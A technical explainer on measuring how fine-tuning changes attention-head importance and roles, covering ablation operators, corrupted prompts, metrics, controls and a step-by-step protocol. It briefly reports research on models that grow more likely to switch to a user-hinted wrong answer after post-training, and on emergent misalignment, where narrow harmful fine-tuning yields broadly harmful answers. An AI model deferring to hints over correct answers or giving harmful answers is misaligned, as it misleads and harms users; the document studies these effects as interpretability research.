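# Attention head importance before and after fine-tuning: how to measure which heads change their role

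## What an attention head does, and what it means for its role to change

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Each of its layers contains several attention heads, parallel units that move information from earlier token positions to the current one. A model with seven or eight billion parameters has roughly a thousand heads. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (Patel, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) counts 784 in Qwen2.5-7B and 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B. After pretraining, the first, large-scale training run, developers usually train a model further so that it follows instructions, handles longer texts or reasons through problems. This post-training, or fine-tuning, changes how much the model relies on each head and sometimes what a head does. Researchers study the change by comparing the heads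 of the base model, from which post-training starts, with those of the post-trained model.

### The residual stream

The model has a vector for each token position, often several thousand numbers long. It starts as the token's embedding, a fixed vector for that token. In each layer, the attention heads add their outputs to it, and so does the MLP layer, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). At any depth, it is just the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier components have added. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns these scores into probabilities.

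Since the stream is a sum, each head's contribution is a separate term in it. Programmers usually implement an attention layer by concatenating the results of all heads and multiplying them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as multiplying each head's result by its own slice of that matrix and adding up the products. An experimenter can therefore remove or replace one head's term without changing the other heads in the layer.

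### One head, step by step

Let $x_j$ be the residual stream vector at position $j$. (The model rescales each vector before a head uses it; the formulas below leave that out.) At position $i$, a head computes its output in four steps:

1. It multiplies $x_i$ by its query matrix to get a query, $q_i = x_i W_Q$, and multiplies the vector at every position up to $i$ by its key matrix to get keys, $k_j = x_j W_K$.
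2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by the square root of the head's dimension $d_h$ (often 64 or 128), and applies the softmax function, which makes the results positive and makes them sum to one. The resulting weights $a_{ij}$ are the attention pattern.
3. It multiplies each $x_j$ by its value matrix to get values, $v_j = x_j W_V$, and averages them with the attention weights.
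4. It multiplies that average by its output matrix $W_O$, which gives a vector of the same length as the residual stream.

In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lightly simplified, the head's output is

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O, \qquad a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i W_Q\,(x_j W_K)^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

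and the layer adds the outputs of all its heads to $x_i$.

As an invented example, suppose a head attends to three positions, one of which holds the word "apple", with scaled scores of 4 for "apple" and 1 for each of the others. Softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions, and the value and output matrices together map the "apple" vector to (2, 0) and each of the other vectors to (0, 1). The head's output is then about (1.82, 0.09). Adding this to a stream of (0.5, 1.0) at the current position gives (2.32, 1.09). If the unembedding gives "apple" a high logit when the first coordinate is large, the head has made "apple" a more likely next word.

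That is the head's direct effect. Its output also stays in the residual stream, where later heads may use it to form their queries, keys or values, and later MLP layers may transform it. Much of a head's contribution can be indirect in this way.

Queries and keys determine where a head reads, and values and the output matrix determine what it writes. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two operations are separable, so training can change one without changing the other. Because the formula also includes $x_i$ and $x_j$, a head's attention pattern and output depend on what earlier layers have written to the residual stream. Training can therefore change the pattern and output without changing the head's own weights.

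### Heads that share keys and values

The steps above give every head four matrices of its own, but most current models use fewer. During text generation, a model must load the keys and values of all earlier tokens from memory for each new token, which is slow. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) proposed grouped-query attention in *GQA* to reduce this load. It divides the query heads into groups, and each group shares one key head and one value head. A single group gives multi-query attention, and as many groups as query heads gives the classic multi-head design. Of the 138 model entries in LLM Architecture Gallery's *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, an undated count, 96 use grouped-query attention or a close relative and 4 use the classic design.

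Qwen3-8B, for instance, has 36 layers, each with 32 query heads and 8 key/value heads, according to the configurations in *BOSCH* (2026). That makes 1,152 query heads, in groups of four that share a key/value head. The query head is still the natural unit for a comparison because it has its own query matrix, attention pattern and slice of the output matrix, and *TransMLA* (2025) writes the layer's output as a sum over query heads. But if training alters one key matrix in Qwen3-8B, the attention scores of all four heads in the group shift together. Counting these as four changed heads counts one change to the weights four times.

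In some newer models, this description applies to fewer layers. The Qwen3.5 configuration in *ArchSpace* (2026) repeats three layers of Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, followed by one full-attention layer. Linear attention compresses the preceding text into a running state of fixed size. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model can then no longer retrieve individual past tokens directly. Researchers can still remove the outputs of heads in a linear-attention layer, but those heads produce no softmax pattern over earlier tokens to compare before and after training.

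### Post-training, and why heads keep their addresses

Post-training takes several forms. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers to example prompts. Preference training raises the probability of answers that people, or a model used in their place, rated above the alternatives. Reinforcement learning with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples a group of answers to one prompt, scores each, and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. Distillation trains a model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model.

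Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts the update, and developers can combine it with any of these objectives. It freezes a weight matrix and learns a correction to it as the product of two much thinner matrices. *Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads* (2025) gives the sizes for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where 28 query heads per layer share 4 key/value heads. At rank 8, the two thin matrices for one layer's value heads contain 28,672 and 4,096 numbers. The full value matrix contains about 1.8 million, so LoRA trains less than 2% as many.

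Researchers identify a head by its layer and its index within the layer, for example layer 14, head 5. Post-training starts from the base model's weights and adjusts them in many small steps, so head 5 of layer 14 in the post-trained model is an altered copy of the head at the same position in the base model. This shared starting point justifies comparing the two. A shared architecture would not be enough, because a layer sums its heads' outputs, so the heads could swap places (in whole groups, where they share keys and values) without affecting the model. Elhage and colleagues add that rotating the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would also leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect head 5 of layer 14 to do the same thing in two models that started from different random weights, even if they give the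 same answers.

For distillation, the valid comparison is between the student before and after distillation, because the teacher's heads don't correspond to the heads at the same addresses in a student with a different origin. Converting a model's architecture also makes its heads harder to match. Ainslie and colleagues turn a multi-head model into a grouped-query one by averaging the key and value matrices within each group and then continuing pretraining. Each query head keeps its address, but it now uses keys and values that come from an average over several heads.

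### Four things that can change

A statement that fine-tuning "changed" a head can refer to any of four things:

- its weights, the numbers in its query, key, value and output matrices;
- its attention pattern, the weights $a_{ij}$ that it produces on a given set of texts;
- its importance, meaning how much a chosen performance measure depends on its output, on a chosen set of inputs;
- its role: which tokens it reads, what information it moves, and what later parts of the model do with that information.

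Each can change while the other three stay as they were. The table gives a constructed case for each.

| What training did | Weights | Attention pattern | Importance | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled the head's value matrix and halved its output matrix | changed | same | same | same |
| Altered an earlier layer, so that the head's spare attention falls on a comma instead of the first token; the value vectors at both are close to zero | same | changed | same | same |
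| Weakened another head that had been copying the same word | same | same | changed | same |
| Altered an earlier layer, so that the position the head attends to now holds the contents of a box instead of its label | same | same | same | changed |

In the top row, the two changes cancel because the head's output depends on the value and output matrices only through their product. (If several heads share a value matrix, training would have to halve each head's slice of the output matrix for the changes to cancel.) A researcher who measured only the distance between the old and new weights would report a large change in a head that behaves exactly as before.

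The bottom row shows the opposite case, in which the head's weights stay the same but its inputs change. The key matrix maps a vector of several thousand numbers down to perhaps 128, so it responds to only some directions in the residual stream, and the value matrix responds to others. After fine-tuning, an earlier MLP layer can change the information along the value directions without affecting the key directions. The attention scores then stay the same, but the head carries different information to the same position. Its importance also stays the same if the model's answers depend on the new information as much as they did on the old. Comparing the head's weights or attention maps before and after fine-tuning would not detect this change.

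Real training mixes these cases. *Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads* mainly applies LoRA to the value matrices alone, so every query and key matrix stays frozen. Attention patterns can still shift from the second layer onwards, because the new values change the residual stream that the frozen matrices act on.

The literature does not always use distinct terms for the four. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Achieve Rapid Task Adaption Via Alternating Attention Head Activation Patterns* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2024) compares a layer-by-head matrix before and after supervised fine-tuning and calls it an "activation pattern". Each entry is a gradient-based estimate of a head's influence on the loss, so the matrix contains importance scores, not attention patterns. The paper calls a head "activated" when its score rises. The head may have taken on a new job, or the model may depend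 more on the old one. Some studies likewise call a head "emergent" when it passes an importance threshold only after training, which also doesn't show whether its job changed.

### Where the question came from

Interest in ranking heads goes back to two papers from May 2019. Both found that removing many heads from a trained model reduced its performance only slightly. Their numbers are now dated, since they come from translation models and BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, and these models had at most a few hundred heads each.

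In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied the 48 attention heads in a translation model's encoder, the half that processes the source sentence. They multiplied each head's output by a gate, added a penalty for every open gate, and continued to train the encoder while keeping the rest of the model fixed. On one English–Russian dataset, they removed 38 of the 48 heads and lost only 0.15 BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches reference translations. On film subtitles, they removed 44 heads and lost 0.25 BLEU. The heads that remained longest were largely those with a recognisable role. Some put their highest attention weight on an adjacent token at least 90% of the time, some followed a grammatical relation such as verb to object, and one in the first layer picked out the rarest words in the sentence.

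In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed attention heads at test time without retraining. They first zeroed the output of one head at a time in an English–French translation model with 96 encoder heads. Only 8 of these removals made a statistically significant difference, and half of those improved the translations. The researchers then removed many heads at once, using a gradient-based importance score to choose them. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's before performance dropped sharply. Leaving only one head in the last layer of attention from decoder to encoder lowered the translation model's score by more than 13 BLEU points.

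Voita and colleagues, who continued training while pruning, kept about a fifth of the encoder heads with almost no loss in translation quality. When Michel and colleagues cut encoder self-attention to a fifth without retraining, BLEU fell from 36 to around 30. The models, languages and selection methods also differed, but retraining probably explains a good part of the gap, since it let the surviving heads take over functions from the removed ones. As the number of heads shrank, Voita and colleagues saw some functions "drift" to other heads, and heads that had tracked neighbouring tokens began to track grammatical relations as well. A head can thus stay in the same position in the model but take on a new role during further training.

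Newer models also have a minority of heads that matter far more than the rest, though removing random heads can also lower accuracy noticeably. Patel and colleagues masked 25 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B and measured accuracy on MMLU-ProX, a multilingual reasoning test. Masking 25 heads chosen because they retrieve words from the context cut average accuracy from 29.3% to 12.1%, while masking 25 random heads cut it to 25.5%. In German, masking random heads lowered accuracy by 8 points.

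Michel and colleagues described the heads they could remove as "redundant given the rest of the model". This qualification matters when comparing heads across training, because training changes the rest of the model too. The researchers also tracked a smaller translation model as it learned. In its first two passes through the data, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, which suggests that the heads were about equally important. From the tenth pass onwards, the researchers could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85–90% of the original score.

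## Setting up a fair before-and-after comparison

A head's importance depends on the inputs and the performance measure as well as on training, so a before-and-after comparison should hold everything except the training constant. This requires several decisions before scoring the heads, and each can affect which heads appear to have changed.

### The pair of models

The "before" model must be the checkpoint from which the "after" model's training started. Names are a poor guide, because developers often release base, instruct and mathematics versions of a model under similar names, and others then fine-tune any of these. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) lists the instruct versions of Qwen2.5-Math as baselines for DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models. If DeepSeek started from the plain versions instead, a head may differ between the two models because of instruction tuning that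 only the baseline received. Comparing weights can show that two models are unrelated, but models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint also have similar weights, so the developer's documentation is needed to identify the starting checkpoint.

Sibling models, which are tuned from the same base, are useful for finding which part of a training recipe caused a change. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) compared Llama-7B with three models tuned from it, one on user conversations and two on the same arithmetic data. One of the arithmetic models was trained with LoRA and the other without. Because their data are the same, a difference between these two models points to the training method.

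Researchers can use intermediate checkpoints to measure the effect of each training stage separately. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied how a hint such as "I think the answer is B" draws a model towards a wrong option in multiple-choice questions. The developers of Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 publish checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, after direct preference optimisation (a form of preference training) and after reinforcement learning. Between the last two checkpoints, the hint's effect on the probability of the wrong option grew in 12 of 13 tests. A comparison of only the base and final models would have combined this rise with the effects of the earlier stages. The exception was Tulu-3 at 70 billion parameters, where reinforcement learning had changed the weights 45 times less than in the 8-billion version, so this null result is weak evidence about the effect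 of reinforcement learning.

### Plain text or chat template

Instruct models usually receive their input in a chat template, which marks where the user's and the assistant's turns begin and end. Base models can handle plain text but often fail in the template. Four of the six base models that Gupta and colleagues tested answered almost no questions correctly in chat format. This distorted the comparison, because the researchers counted how often a model switched from a correct answer to the hinted one, and a model that is rarely correct has few correct answers to switch from. In chat format, post-training seemed to increase this switching in four models, but the increase reversed or disappeared in three of them when the researchers used plain text.

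Plain text is therefore the fairer choice for a capability that both models have. Its weakness is that people rarely use an instruct model that way, and the template can affect how heads behave. Gupta and colleagues gave the Llama-3.1-8B base model eight ordinary dialogue turns before each question, without further training. On questions where an aligned model follows the hint, the base model's rate of switching rose from 0.22 to 0.69. In a separate test, the same eight texts without chat roles did not increase the hint's effect. Testing both models in both formats shows whether a difference comes from the training or the template. Within each format, both models should receive identical tokens, so that a head's output at a given position can be compared between them.

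### One text for both models, or each model's own

Post-training also changes what a model writes. A reasoning model may produce a page of working where its base model writes two lines. Some studies score each model on its own answers, as Park and colleagues do when they build each model's prompts from its own samples. This tests each model on text it would produce. But a higher score after training can then mean that the model relies more on the head, or only that the new text has more places where the head is useful.

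Running both models on both sets of text separates these explanations. Suppose a head copies numbers from earlier lines of working. A researcher samples 200 solutions from each model and feeds all 400 to both models as input, so neither model generates new text. The head's score is the average amount by which removing it lowers the log-probability of the next number, measured in nats (natural-log units).

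| | Text by the base model | Text by the post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Post-trained model | 0.12 | 0.40 |

With each model on its own text, the head's importance appears to quadruple, from 0.10 to 0.40. But the base model already depends on the head almost as much when it reads the longer solutions. Write $I(B,p)$ for the head's importance in the base model $B$ on the post-trained model's text $p$, and likewise for the other cells. The total change splits into two parts:

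$$I(P,p)-I(B,b)=\tfrac12\big[I(P,b)-I(B,b)+I(P,p)-I(B,p)\big]+\tfrac12\big[I(B,p)-I(B,b)+I(P,p)-I(P,b)\big]$$

The apparent rise of 0.30 is the sum of the average effect of changing the model (0.035) and the average effect of changing the text (0.265).

These averages can mislead when the two effects depend on each other. If the first three cells were all 0.10 and the last 0.40, both parts would be 0.15, even though the head became more important only for the new model on the new text. Measuring only on the base model's text would show no change, so it is best to report all four numbers. Each model also predicts its own writing better, so part of any difference may come from unfamiliar style. Testing both models on textbook solutions, which neither wrote, helps check for this.

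### The corrupted prompt

Many scoring methods replace a head's output with its output on a second, corrupted prompt. The score reflects only the information that differs between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre traces how the model handles the landmark, while translating the prompt into Italian traces how it represents the language and may not affect the heads that recall the landmark's location.

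They also list corruptions for a standard test, the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which should end in "Mary". Three of them show how much depends on the choice:

| Corrupted names | What stays the same | What the scores trace |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | the two names and their order | which name is the answer, and where it stands |
| Mary and John … Mary | the answer is the second name | which name is the answer |
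| Alice and Bob … Charlie | only the rest of the sentence | every part of the model that the task involves |

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested different ways of corrupting the prompt on GPT-2 small, where earlier work had identified three main "name mover" heads that copy the answer to the output. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", they detected only one of the three. When they changed the first two names instead, almost every variant of activation patching detected all three. Two studies that use different corruptions can therefore identify different heads as important, even in the same model.

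Instead of replacing words, researchers can add random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens, which requires no matching prompt. Zhang and Nanda advise against this where a replacement is possible. In normal sentences, the name mover heads put 0.58 of their attention on the answer. With noise, they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other, which suggests that the noise also disrupted how the heads themselves operate. Noise poses a further risk in a comparison of two models, because the same noise may disrupt one more than the other.

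How much of the prompt to change depends on the purpose. Prakash and colleagues asked models which object was in a given box, and their corrupted prompts randomised the queried box, all the labels and all the objects. This identifies heads involved throughout the task, but a narrower change can help distinguish heads that carry a label from those that carry an object. The original and fine-tuned models need the same prompt pairs, and the corruption has to change the answer in both.

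### The performance measure

Zhang and Nanda favour the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a chosen wrong one, as do Heimersheim and Nanda. A head that raises the logits of all names equally doesn't change this difference, so the measure isolates the choice between "Mary" and "John". It is also close to a sum of the components' contributions, because the residual stream is a sum. But a replacement that causes general damage to the model can look like an improvement by lowering the wrong answer's logit, so the two logits are worth checking separately.

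Logits can also grow during post-training, which makes raw differences hard to compare between models. Zhang and Nanda divide the effect of restoring a head's clean output in the corrupted run by the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

$$\text{score}=\frac{LD_{\text{restored}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the base model's logit difference is 2 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, and restoring a head moves it from −2 to −1. In the post-trained model the values are 6 and −6, and restoring the same head moves the difference from −6 to −3. The raw effect has tripled from 1 to 3, but the score, which divides that effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted values, is 0.25 in both models. The results should include both numbers, because the head's contribution grew while its share of the gap stayed the same.

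Loss, the negative log-probability of the correct token, doesn't require choosing a wrong answer for comparison and works on ordinary text. It changes little once a model is nearly certain, so a head in a confident post-trained model may seem unimportant. It also doesn't distinguish heads that promote the right name from heads that promote names in general. Raw probability can also miss heads that work against the correct answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the corrupted prompt had already reduced that answer's probability to 0.03, so such a head could lower it by at most another 0.03. The researchers' detection threshold missed one of two known heads of this kind, while the logit difference revealed both.

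KL divergence compares the model's whole output distribution with and without the intervention. It suits open-ended text, where no single token is correct, but it also counts changes in tone or format that have nothing to do with the task. The reference is each model's own output with the head intact, so a high value means that removing the head changes the output a lot, whether the head was helpful or harmful.

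The accuracy of full generations is closest to what users care about, but it changes only when a right answer becomes wrong or a wrong one becomes right. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) cites a case in OLMoE 1B-7B where a group of heads shifted the logit difference without changing the top answer. Accuracy is still a useful final check on a measure that reads only one token. Gupta and colleagues found that post-training raised OLMo-2's rate of switching to the hinted answer from 0.33 to 0.43. The increase was statistically significant when they read answers from the logits of the option letters (p = 0.04), but not when they scored generated text (p = 0.21).

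### When the base model cannot do the task

If the base model never gets a task right, removing a head cannot lower its accuracy. Every head then has zero measured importance before fine-tuning, and any head that matters afterwards looks newly important. Normalised logit differences can instead produce huge, meaningless scores, because the gap in the denominator may be close to zero.

A continuous measure helps only partly. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested GPT-2 small on addition problems, and it solved none. The log-probability of the correct answers, which averaged −7.44 nats, could still rise or fall when a head was removed. Such changes show that the head affects the model's output, but not that it helps the model add, since the model doesn't add the numbers.

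A better remedy is to test both models under conditions where they succeed, such as plain text, easier items or prompts with a few worked examples. Gupta and colleagues compare models mainly on items that both answer correctly without the hint. This avoids a floor effect but favours easy items, so the results may not extend to the problems that training taught the model to solve. The box task of Prakash and colleagues mostly avoids this difficulty because Llama-7B already scored 0.66, against 0.14 for guessing, and the arithmetic-tuned models scored 0.82. Where no suitable items exist, an early training checkpoint that can do the task may replace the base model, though the comparison then covers only the later part of training. Without either, the head's importance before training is unknown rather than zero.

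### Training controls and random heads

Any further training changes a model, so a difference between the base and post-trained models isn't necessarily caused by the content of the training data. To account for this, researchers can train a control model from the same base, for the same number of steps and with the same settings, on data unrelated to the behaviour in question.

As a control, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 generic assistant examples without any hints. In chat format, it then followed hints at least as often as a model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning on 939,000 examples. Fine-tuning on 200 examples of code had about the same effect. The control was far smaller than the training it stood in for, which strengthens a positive result because it shows that little training was enough. If the control had shown no effect, the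 reason could have been either its content or its size.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses a different kind of control, a model fine-tuned on benign medical data. The paper is about models that give harmful answers on many subjects after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Restoring the base model's outputs at selected heads sharply reduced the harmful answers. Restoring five such heads in the benign model barely changed a score for preferring one answer over another, from −0.151 to −0.147, but that check used only ten pairs of answers.

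Two runs with the same number of steps can change the weights by different amounts. Park and colleagues matched the data exposure of supervised fine-tuning to that of GRPO, but in their main runs the learning rate was 40 times higher for supervised fine-tuning. Reporting how far the weights moved in each run lets readers see such differences.

A separate comparison with random sets of heads tests whether the selected heads matter more than others would. The random heads should come from the same layers as the selected ones, because some layers affect the output more than others whatever the task. Using half of the examples in a copying task, Huang selected the five heads in GPT-2 small whose removal most reduced the log-probability of the right word. Four of them were in the first two layers. On the other half, removing one of the five reduced the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average.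 Huang also drew 1,000 random sets with the same number of heads from each layer, leaving out the five selected heads and never repeating a head within a set. The average reduction for these sets was 0.051 nats, and none reached 0.412. Because each set's score is an average of single-head effects, the draws needed no new model runs. Removing several heads at once would need a run for every set.

The held-out half is especially important in a before-and-after study because the heads with the largest measured increase in importance owe part of it to chance, and the increase usually shrinks on fresh examples. Both models should also be tested with the same random sets of heads. If the post-trained model is more fragile in general, removing random heads will also reduce its performance more, and the increase for the selected heads has to exceed the increase for random ones.

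Comparing against random sets of heads is a weak test when the experiment keeps the selected heads and removes all others. Prakash and colleagues kept 72 of Llama-7B's 1,024 heads and preserved its accuracy, while ten random sets of the same size scored close to zero. Almost any random set would fail with so few heads left.

### A protocol for a base and instruct pair

Suppose we compare an 8-billion-parameter base model with its instruct version to find out whether instruction tuning made the heads that look up the contents of a box more important. The sample sizes below are illustrative.

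1. Confirm in the developer's documentation that the instruct model started from this base model. Download any checkpoints between the two and record how far the weights moved at each stage.
2. Write 600 prompts that place seven objects in seven labelled boxes and ask for the contents of one. Use objects that are a single token. Set 300 prompts aside for testing.
3. Prepare each prompt in plain text and in the chat template, and give both models identical tokens in each format.
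4. For the corrupted version, change only the label in the question, so that another object becomes the right answer and the length stays the same.
5. Run both models without any intervention. Keep the prompts on which both prefer the right object in the clean and the corrupted version. If fewer than 100 remain in a format, report importance in that format as unmeasurable.
6. Score every head by the logit difference between the two objects, raw and normalised. Record the log-probability of the right object as well.
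7. Select the ten heads with the largest increase on the first 300 prompts and measure them again on the other 300. Compare the base model's rankings on the two halves to estimate the noise floor, the disagreement that appears when nothing of interest has changed.
8. Draw 1,000 random sets of ten heads from the same layers, excluding the selected ten, and compute their change between the two models on the test prompts.
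9. Train a control from the base model on generic dialogues without lookup questions, and score it in the same way. If matching the full instruction tuning costs too much, train a smaller control and treat only a positive result as informative.
10. To extend the claim to free-form answers, sample 200 from each model and score both models on all 400. Then remove the ten heads together and check the accuracy of newly generated answers.
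11. Attribute a rise in importance to the content of the instruction tuning only if it holds on the test prompts and exceeds both the rise in a control of matching size and the rise for random heads. If it appears in only one format, limit the claim to that format.

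## Scoring heads by removing or replacing their output

The most direct way to score a head is ablation, which means replacing the head's output and measuring how much worse the model performs.

1. Run the model on the chosen prompts and record its performance.
2. Run it on the same prompts again. At the head in question, overwrite the vector that it adds to the residual stream, usually at every token position. All later layers then compute from the altered stream.
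3. Subtract the second result from the first.

If $\mathcal M$ is a measure on which higher is better, $f$ the intact model and $f_{\setminus h}$ the model with head $h$ ablated, the head's importance is the performance drop

$$\Delta(h)=\mathcal M(f)-\mathcal M(f_{\setminus h})$$

If removing or replacing a head's output lowers the logit difference from 3.0 to 2.2, the head's importance is 0.8. A negative value means the model does better without the head. For a loss, where lower is better, importance is the loss after the change minus the intact model's loss. In a before-and-after comparison, each model's drop is relative to its own intact performance.

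### What to put in the head's place

The formula leaves open what replaces the head's output, and the choice can change the result several times over. Park and colleagues split the output at token position $t$ on input $x$ into two parts:

$$a_{h,t}(x)=\mu_{h,t}+\delta_{h,t}(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the head's average output over a set of reference prompts, and $\delta$ is the deviation from that average on this particular input. The four common operators treat these parts differently:

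- Zero ablation writes a vector of zeros and so removes both parts.
- Mean ablation writes $\mu$ and removes only the deviation.
- Resample ablation writes the head's output on another, randomly chosen prompt. This keeps $\mu$ but swaps the right deviation for a wrong one.
- Optimal ablation writes the constant vector that harms the model least. It removes the deviation and may also move the average.

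Suppose a head's output along some direction is 3.5 when a box holds a fruit and 2.5 when it holds a tool, with half of the prompts in each case. The average output is 3, and each prompt's output is 0.5 above or below it. Suppose also that the model's loss grows with the square of any change along this direction, and that fine-tuning raises both outputs by 1.

| Operator | Loss in general ($\sigma^2$ is the variance of the output) | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
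|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $\mu^2+\sigma^2$ | 9.25 | 16.25 |
| Mean | $\sigma^2$ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Resample | $2\sigma^2$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Optimal | $\sigma^2$ | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The head separates fruit from tools just as well as before, but its importance under zero ablation has risen by three quarters because its average output grew. Optimal and mean ablation give the same result here only because the invented loss is quadratic. In a real model, later layers process the head's output in more complicated ways, and the constant that raises the loss least can be far from the mean.

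Mean ablation scores depend on which reference prompts are averaged. These should share a template with the test prompts, so that the average at each position covers comparable words. But, as with corrupted prompts, the score then reflects only what differs between the prompts. If the answer to every prompt is an object, a head that only makes objects more likely than other words scores near zero. Each model also needs its own average, because inserting the base model's average into the post-trained model would add the shift between the two averages to the head's score.

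Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt a model. It deletes information about the input, which is the loss an importance score should capture, and it may insert false information, which they call spoofing. In the example above, resampling can put the signal for a tool into a prompt about a fruit. A replacement can also conflict with the rest of the residual stream in a way that never occurred in training, which may make later layers produce incoherent results.

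To keep spoofing low, they look for the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb E_{x}\,\mathcal L\big(f(x;\,a_h=a),\,f(x)\big)$$

The loss $\mathcal L$ compares the ablated model's predictions with the intact model's. Replacing a head's output with the best constant gives the lowest average loss of any replacement that is independent of the input, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and its loss is an average of theirs. Any loss above this minimum under zero, mean or resample ablation therefore comes from spoofing.

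Li and Janson measured this extra loss in GPT-2 small on the sentences about Mary and John. For the median component (an attention head or MLP layer), the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of that under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. They also ranked the components by importance under each method and compared each ranking with the one from corrupted prompts, in which other names replace the original ones. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. Corrupted prompts are an imperfect standard because their outputs can still carry useful information about the original sentence, and the comparison covers only one task in one small model. Still, zero ablation ranked the components clearly differently from the other methods.

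### The case for zero ablation, and against it

Zero ablation remains common because it needs no reference prompts. Park and colleagues used it to test heads that appear in a model's reasoning circuits after post-training. They had first tried mean ablation in a small pilot on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with problems from AMC, an American mathematics competition. They compared five heads from the reasoning model's circuits with five from the base model's. Ablating either set cut the score from about 60 to about 50, so the pilot showed no clear difference between the two sets.

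Park and colleagues say their mathematics problems vary too much in length, content and stage of reasoning to give a faithful average, so they chose zero ablation, a deliberately aggressive test that switches a group of heads off completely. They treat a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal, not as a precise estimate of what the heads do.

That is a fair limit on the claim, but the pilot result has two possible explanations. The averages may have been poor, or the two sets of heads may matter about equally for AMC. Mean ablation lowered the model's score by ten points in both cases, so it was strong enough to have an effect. If zero ablation gives different results for such sets, the difference may come from the size of their average outputs. When only zero ablation shows a change after fine-tuning, it is worth checking whether the head's average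 output has grown.

The main objection to zero ablation is that it moves the model away from its normal activations. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, point out that any ablation may create internal states that no real input would produce and that the model was not trained to handle. Zeroing is the most disruptive because it changes the length of the residual stream vector the most.

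This length matters because the model rescales the stream before unembedding it, dividing by a factor $S$ proportional to the length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, so the factor falls to $S'$ and all remaining contributions to the logits grow. Let $DE$ be the head's direct effect on the correct token's logit. For a head whose output reaches no later component except this rescaling, Rushing and Nanda derive

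$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

If the correct token's logit is 15 and a head's direct effect on it is 0.5, removing the head gives $\Delta DE=-0.5$. When $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, a drop less than half the size of the head's direct effect. When $S/S'$ is 1.04, the change is 0.60 − 0.52 = +0.08, so removing a helpful head appears to improve the model.

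Rushing and Nanda observed this reversal when they zeroed a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, a small open model. For another head in that layer, they checked the tokens on which it had the largest direct effect. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. They recommend either avoiding zero ablation or keeping the scaling factor at its original value during the ablated run.

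### Redundancy and self-repair

An unimportant score can also hide a head that does a lot of work. Two heads may both mark the right name for a later head to copy, and either mark may be enough. Removing one then changes almost nothing. This is redundancy, and it requires no reaction from the rest of the model. In self-repair, later components change their own output when a head is missing and make up for part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda define its size as

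$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta DE$$

Suppose a head directly adds 2.0 to the correct logit. When a researcher removes the head, a backup head in a later layer adds an extra 1.5. The logit falls by only 0.5, and self-repair is −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5. Now suppose fine-tuning changes the backup head so that it no longer adds the extra 1.5 when the first head is removed.

| | Base model | Post-trained model |
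|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of the head | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Added by the backup after ablation | 1.5 | 0 |
| Importance measured by ablation | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The head's importance has quadrupled, although its weights, attention pattern and output are unchanged. Fine-tuning could also create a backup, which would lower the head's importance without changing the head.

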